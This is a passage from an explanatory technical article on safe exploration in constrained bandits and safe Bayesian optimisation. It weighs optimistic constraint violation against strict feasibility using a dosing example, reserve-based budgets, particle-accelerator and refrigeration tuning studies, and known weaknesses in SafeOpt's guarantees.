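That break-even value depends heavily on the baseline. By the earlier rough estimate, an always-feasible algorithm with confidence widths like DOSLB's would have had regret of around 1,600, which lowers the value to 2. If we keep Safe-LTS as the baseline but credit DOSLB with the reward it earned above the benchmark, the value rises to about 11. These figures all come from one two-dimensional problem and 30 runs.

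A larger simulation by Gangrade and Saligrama, with nine dimensions, nine unknown constraints and 50,000 rounds, is less favourable to optimism. Without resampling, their optimistic method had a median regret of about 600 but a total violation of around 3,300, which is 0.066 per round, or about a quarter of the limit. For the break-even point to be 9 units of regret per unit of violation here as well, an always-feasible algorithm would have needed a regret above 30,000, when no action can earn more than 50,000 over the run.

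### Choosing a margin from the price

With one drug, a doctor can also pick a dose between the two extremes. Raising the dose by a tiny amount gains 1 unit of benefit per mg if the dose is still below the true limit, and costs 2λ per mg if it is above. The two balance when the chance of being above the limit is

1/(1 + 2λ).

At λ = 0.5 this is 50%, so the doctor should aim at the estimated limit. At λ = 5 it is 9%, so the doctor should aim 1.3 standard errors below the estimate. At λ = 500 it is 0.1%, and the target is 3.1 standard errors below.

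The formula for β behind the strict guarantee gives a margin of at least 5.3 standard errors. For that margin to be the best choice, λ would have to be about 9 million mg per point, so that a single point of violation outweighed the benefit of the whole trial. Harm proportional to the violation can easily justify a cautious margin, but hardly ever one this wide. Other kinds of harm provide better reasons for strict feasibility.

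### When harm is not proportional to the excess

The table repeats the break-even calculation for four kinds of harm. In each case the strict doctor's shortfall is 300 mg over 10,000 patients and 3,000 mg over a million.

| What counts as harm | Optimistic total, 10,000 patients | Optimistic total, 1,000,000 patients | Break-even price, 10,000 patients | Break-even price, 1,000,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
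| Points over the limit | 600 | 6,000 | 0.5 mg | 0.5 mg |
| Patients over the limit | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.03 mg | 0.003 mg |
| Points beyond a tolerance of 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 3.3 mg | 33 mg |
| Squared points over the limit | 143 | 185 | 2.1 mg | 16 mg |

A fixed penalty per violated round, such as a fine, weighs heavily against optimism, because the optimistic doctor puts nearly every patient slightly over the limit. The millionth excess, of 0.003 points, is penalized as much as the first, of 8 points. A margin of three standard errors would still put about 1,350 patients over the limit. If each violation is penalized as much as 1 mg of shortfall, moving to four standard errors is worthwhile, because it adds 1,000 mg of shortfall but leaves only about 32 patients over.

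With a tolerance, the harm soon stops growing while the pessimistic doctor's shortfall continues to grow, so a long trial favours optimism instead. But this comparison lets only the optimistic doctor use the tolerance. If the pessimistic doctor works to a limit of 12.1 points, the shortfall is only the 45 mg worked out earlier, with no harm by this measure. Dividing 45 by 90 again gives a break-even value of 0.5. If small excesses are harmless, the designer can include the tolerance in the limit and keep the always-feasible algorithm.

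Squared harm comes between these cases. Late excesses cost almost nothing, and the first patient alone accounts for 64 of the 185 squared points.

### A resource that can be repaid

Some overspending does no harm as long as a reserve can cover it, as with the battery that Aggarwal uses to interpret budget violation. If the battery starts full, the amount missing from it follows the rule

missing after round t = max(0, missing before + overspend in round t).

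The budget violation is the largest amount ever missing from the battery. Suppose a building's net energy use over five hours is +3, −1, +2, −5 and +4 kWh relative to its allowance. The amount missing from its battery is then 3, 2, 4, 0 and 4 kWh, so a 4 kWh battery is enough. The total violation of 9 kWh would overstate the battery size needed, and the net violation of 3 kWh would understate it.

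When a resource never refills, regret should be compared with the cost of one unit of capacity. An algorithm that overspends only a little in every round has no advantage by this measure, because the overspending accumulates. The learner has to offset it by underspending in other rounds, as LEDGER does.

Aggarwal's upper bound for LEDGER applies to the expected budget violation, so a reserve equal to the bound may be too small in some runs. By Markov's inequality, a reserve 20 times as large is enough in at least 95% of runs.

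A company's revenue can work in a similar way, except that the reserve starts empty. In *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), the learner tests new versions of a web page, and its total revenue so far may never fall more than 10% below what the default page would have earned. If the default page earns 0.5 per visitor, each visitor who sees it adds 0.05 to the reserve. Testing a page that might earn nothing uses up to 0.45, so nine default visits build enough reserve for one test.

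The simplest method shows only the default page until the reserve could cover the worst-case regret of the entire run. If that regret is 1,000, the company has to show the default page to 20,000 visitors first, and the worst-case regret bound grows by a factor of about 1/0.05, or 20. The method of Wu and colleagues instead tests other pages whenever a cautious estimate of the reserve is high enough, and otherwise shows the default page. With random rewards, this adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it.

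Their lower bound shows that a term like this is unavoidable, even if the company checks its revenue only at the end. Requiring the revenue condition to hold at every moment therefore doesn't worsen the best worst-case rate. This is possible because the condition applies to a running total, so individual tests can still lose money.

### A failure that ends the run

If a violation can end the run, earlier violations lose more. Suppose every point of excess has the same small chance of stopping the trial, after which nobody else receives the drug. Stopping at patient t then loses 6 mg for each remaining patient. The optimistic doctor's largest excesses come early, and on average two thirds of the trial remains when a point of excess occurs. The expected loss reaches 3,000 mg, the amount optimism saves, when the chance that the trial is stopped at some point is only 0.075%.

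Even this calculation assumes that the risk is proportional to the excess. Suppose a pipe bursts at 5 bar over its limit. One excess of 6 bar and 60 excesses of 0.1 bar have the same total violation, but only the first bursts the pipe. A designer therefore cannot determine from the total whether the pipe will survive.

Failure can also become unavoidable before it happens, so Xiong and colleagues plan backwards from unsafe states. If a car needs four steps to stop, the constraint has to apply four steps before the wall, because after that the car can no longer stop in time.

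Strict feasibility doesn't remove this risk, because a chance δ of violation remains. If δ is 0.05 and any violation would end the trial at the start, the expected loss could be as high as 300,000 mg. Lowering δ to 0.00005 reduces that maximum to 300 mg. For a million patients, the lower δ raises β by about 0.7, which adds only about 700 mg to the shortfall. When a failure would end the run, the designer should choose δ based on the size of the loss, because the customary 5% may be far too high.

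### Who bears the excess

Chen and colleagues give three reasons for treating many limits as soft:

- The body's response to a dose is continuous, so a score just above the limit has practically the same effect as one just below it.
- Engineers choose components with wide safety factors, so a load slightly above the nominal limit breaks nothing.
- The constraint applies only to a mean.

The dosing example illustrates the third reason. Raising the mean score from 12 to 12.1 increases the share of patients above 12 points from 50% to 54%. At the millionth patient's excess of 0.003 points, the share is only 50.1%.

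The argument is weaker for the first few patients, starting with the one who is 8 points over the limit. The first 1% of patients bear about 10% of the total violation. If we limit only the total, we accept these excesses in exchange for later improvements, but the patients who bear them don't benefit from the better estimate. This is the main moral objection to using a total, and it applies even when the average violation is low.

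Strict feasibility also burdens early patients, who receive weaker treatment while the doctor is still learning. That is usually preferable when the illness is mild compared with the side effects, but an untreated fatal disease may be worse than 8 points of toxicity.

The argument from safety factors also has a weakness. Designers include a safety factor to cover problems such as poor material or unexpected loads, so an optimiser that regularly uses part of it leaves less protection against those problems.

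### Experience with tuning machines

Most of the practical evidence comes from a related method called Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next machine settings to try. Safe versions try only settings that meet the limits even under the model's cautious estimate, which is the same idea as the pessimistic set.

In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) used safe versions of Bayesian optimization on working accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. On the proton accelerator, they tried to reduce beam losses. Crossing any of 224 limits could stop the beam, and each stop loses a largely fixed amount of time because the beam has to be restarted. Where possible, they used the machine's warning levels as limits, to leave some room before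 a shutdown.

In the first test, at low beam intensity with five settings to tune, two methods that ignored the limits stopped the beam, at steps 12 and 19. A third, CMA-ES, crossed a warning level but kept running. CMA-ES and all the safe versions reached a final loss of about 0.1, and one of the safe versions improved fastest. Enforcing strict limits did not visibly worsen the final result, but each step took about 1.5 seconds to compute, compared with 0.01 seconds for the same kind of model without constraints.

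At full beam intensity with 16 settings, one safe version completed the task twice without stopping the beam. CMA-ES caused a shutdown after 50 steps, and another safe version caused one after 110. These runs are too few to establish a failure rate or a regret rate, but they show that strict methods can work on a machine where a violation can shut off the beam.

Cooling equipment can tolerate more violation. In *VABO*, Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021) tuned a detailed simulation of a vapour-compression system, the type of machine used in air conditioners, with a limit of 331 K on the temperature of the refrigerant leaving the compressor. Brief, small excesses do little damage, but large ones can break down the oil or strain the pipes, so the researchers measured harm as the square of the excess and allowed a total of 10. This permits one step about 3.2 K over the limit, or ten steps 1 K over.

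At each step, VABO considers only settings that will probably stay within a chosen share of the remaining allowance. If the chance of exceeding that share is 0.25% at every step, the chance of exceeding the total allowance at some point in 20 steps is at most about 5%. Among the permitted settings, VABO picks the one with the highest expected improvement weighted by the chance of meeting the limit.

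With a violation allowance of 10, VABO reduced power use by about 9% in 20 steps and improved much faster than safe Bayesian optimisation. A method that learned the limit but had no cap on violation improved slightly more slowly than VABO, and its violation was more than ten times the allowance. Doubling the allowance to 20 brought little further gain.

VABO also beat safe Bayesian optimisation when its violation allowance was zero, which complicates the case for permitting violation. Xu and colleagues suggest that the safe method wastes trials on enlarging its safe set in places that don't help. As with Safe-LTS, some of the apparent disadvantage of strict feasibility came from the particular algorithm used to enforce it.

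### What the strict guarantee leaves uncovered

The usual strict guarantee can fail with probability δ, and it covers only the mean constraint value, not individual measurements. Kirschner and colleagues therefore recommend an extra margin when measurements are noisy, and they used 10% of the critical value in their low-intensity test. A safe version caused the shutdown in an earlier configuration without this margin. They attribute the shutdown either to noise in a signal close to its limit or to a poor model, which combined all 224 limits into one.

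Leaving a margin for individual outcomes can mean giving up far more of the drug than learning does. To keep each patient's score below 12 points with about 98% probability, the doctor has to aim for a mean of 10, which means a dose of 5 mg. Over a million patients, the margin reduces the total dose by 1,000,000 mg, compared with 3,000 mg for learning the slope, and about 23,000 patients would still exceed 12 points.

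A wrong model can void the guarantee. Suppose the score rises by 2 points per mg up to 5 mg and by 4 points per mg above that, so the highest feasible dose is 5.5 mg. A doctor who assumes a straight line and has tested only lower doses will become confident that 5.9 mg is safe. The predicted score at that dose is 11.8, but the true mean is 13.6. More data from low doses would increase the doctor's confidence without making the prediction more accurate.

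Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, found two such problems in SafeOpt, a widely used family of safe methods. First, as far as they know, all earlier implementations replaced the proven multiplier on the uncertainty with a convenient constant, usually 2, which removes the theoretical guarantee. In the dosing example, a margin of two standard errors would put about 23,000 of a million patients over the limit.

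The second problem remains even with the proven multiplier, which requires an upper bound on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this bound from what they know about a machine. In their experiments, setting the bound too low caused significant violations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that if the bound is very high, the safe set may stop growing, which leaves the algorithm stuck near its starting point.

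Their alternative, LoSBO, bases safety on two quantities that engineers can more often estimate: the steepest possible slope of the function and the largest possible measurement error. The statistical model still guides the search, but its errors no longer affect safety. But if either quantity is wrong, the guarantee fails again.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) still uses the norm but estimates a cautious upper bound on it from the data. In a small test problem, its algorithm explored safely, while SafeOpt was either too cautious or tried unsafe points, depending on SafeOpt's settings. The algorithm also safely tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a laboratory device in which a rotating arm balances a pendulum upright. Its safety guarantee is statistical, so a small chance of failure remains.
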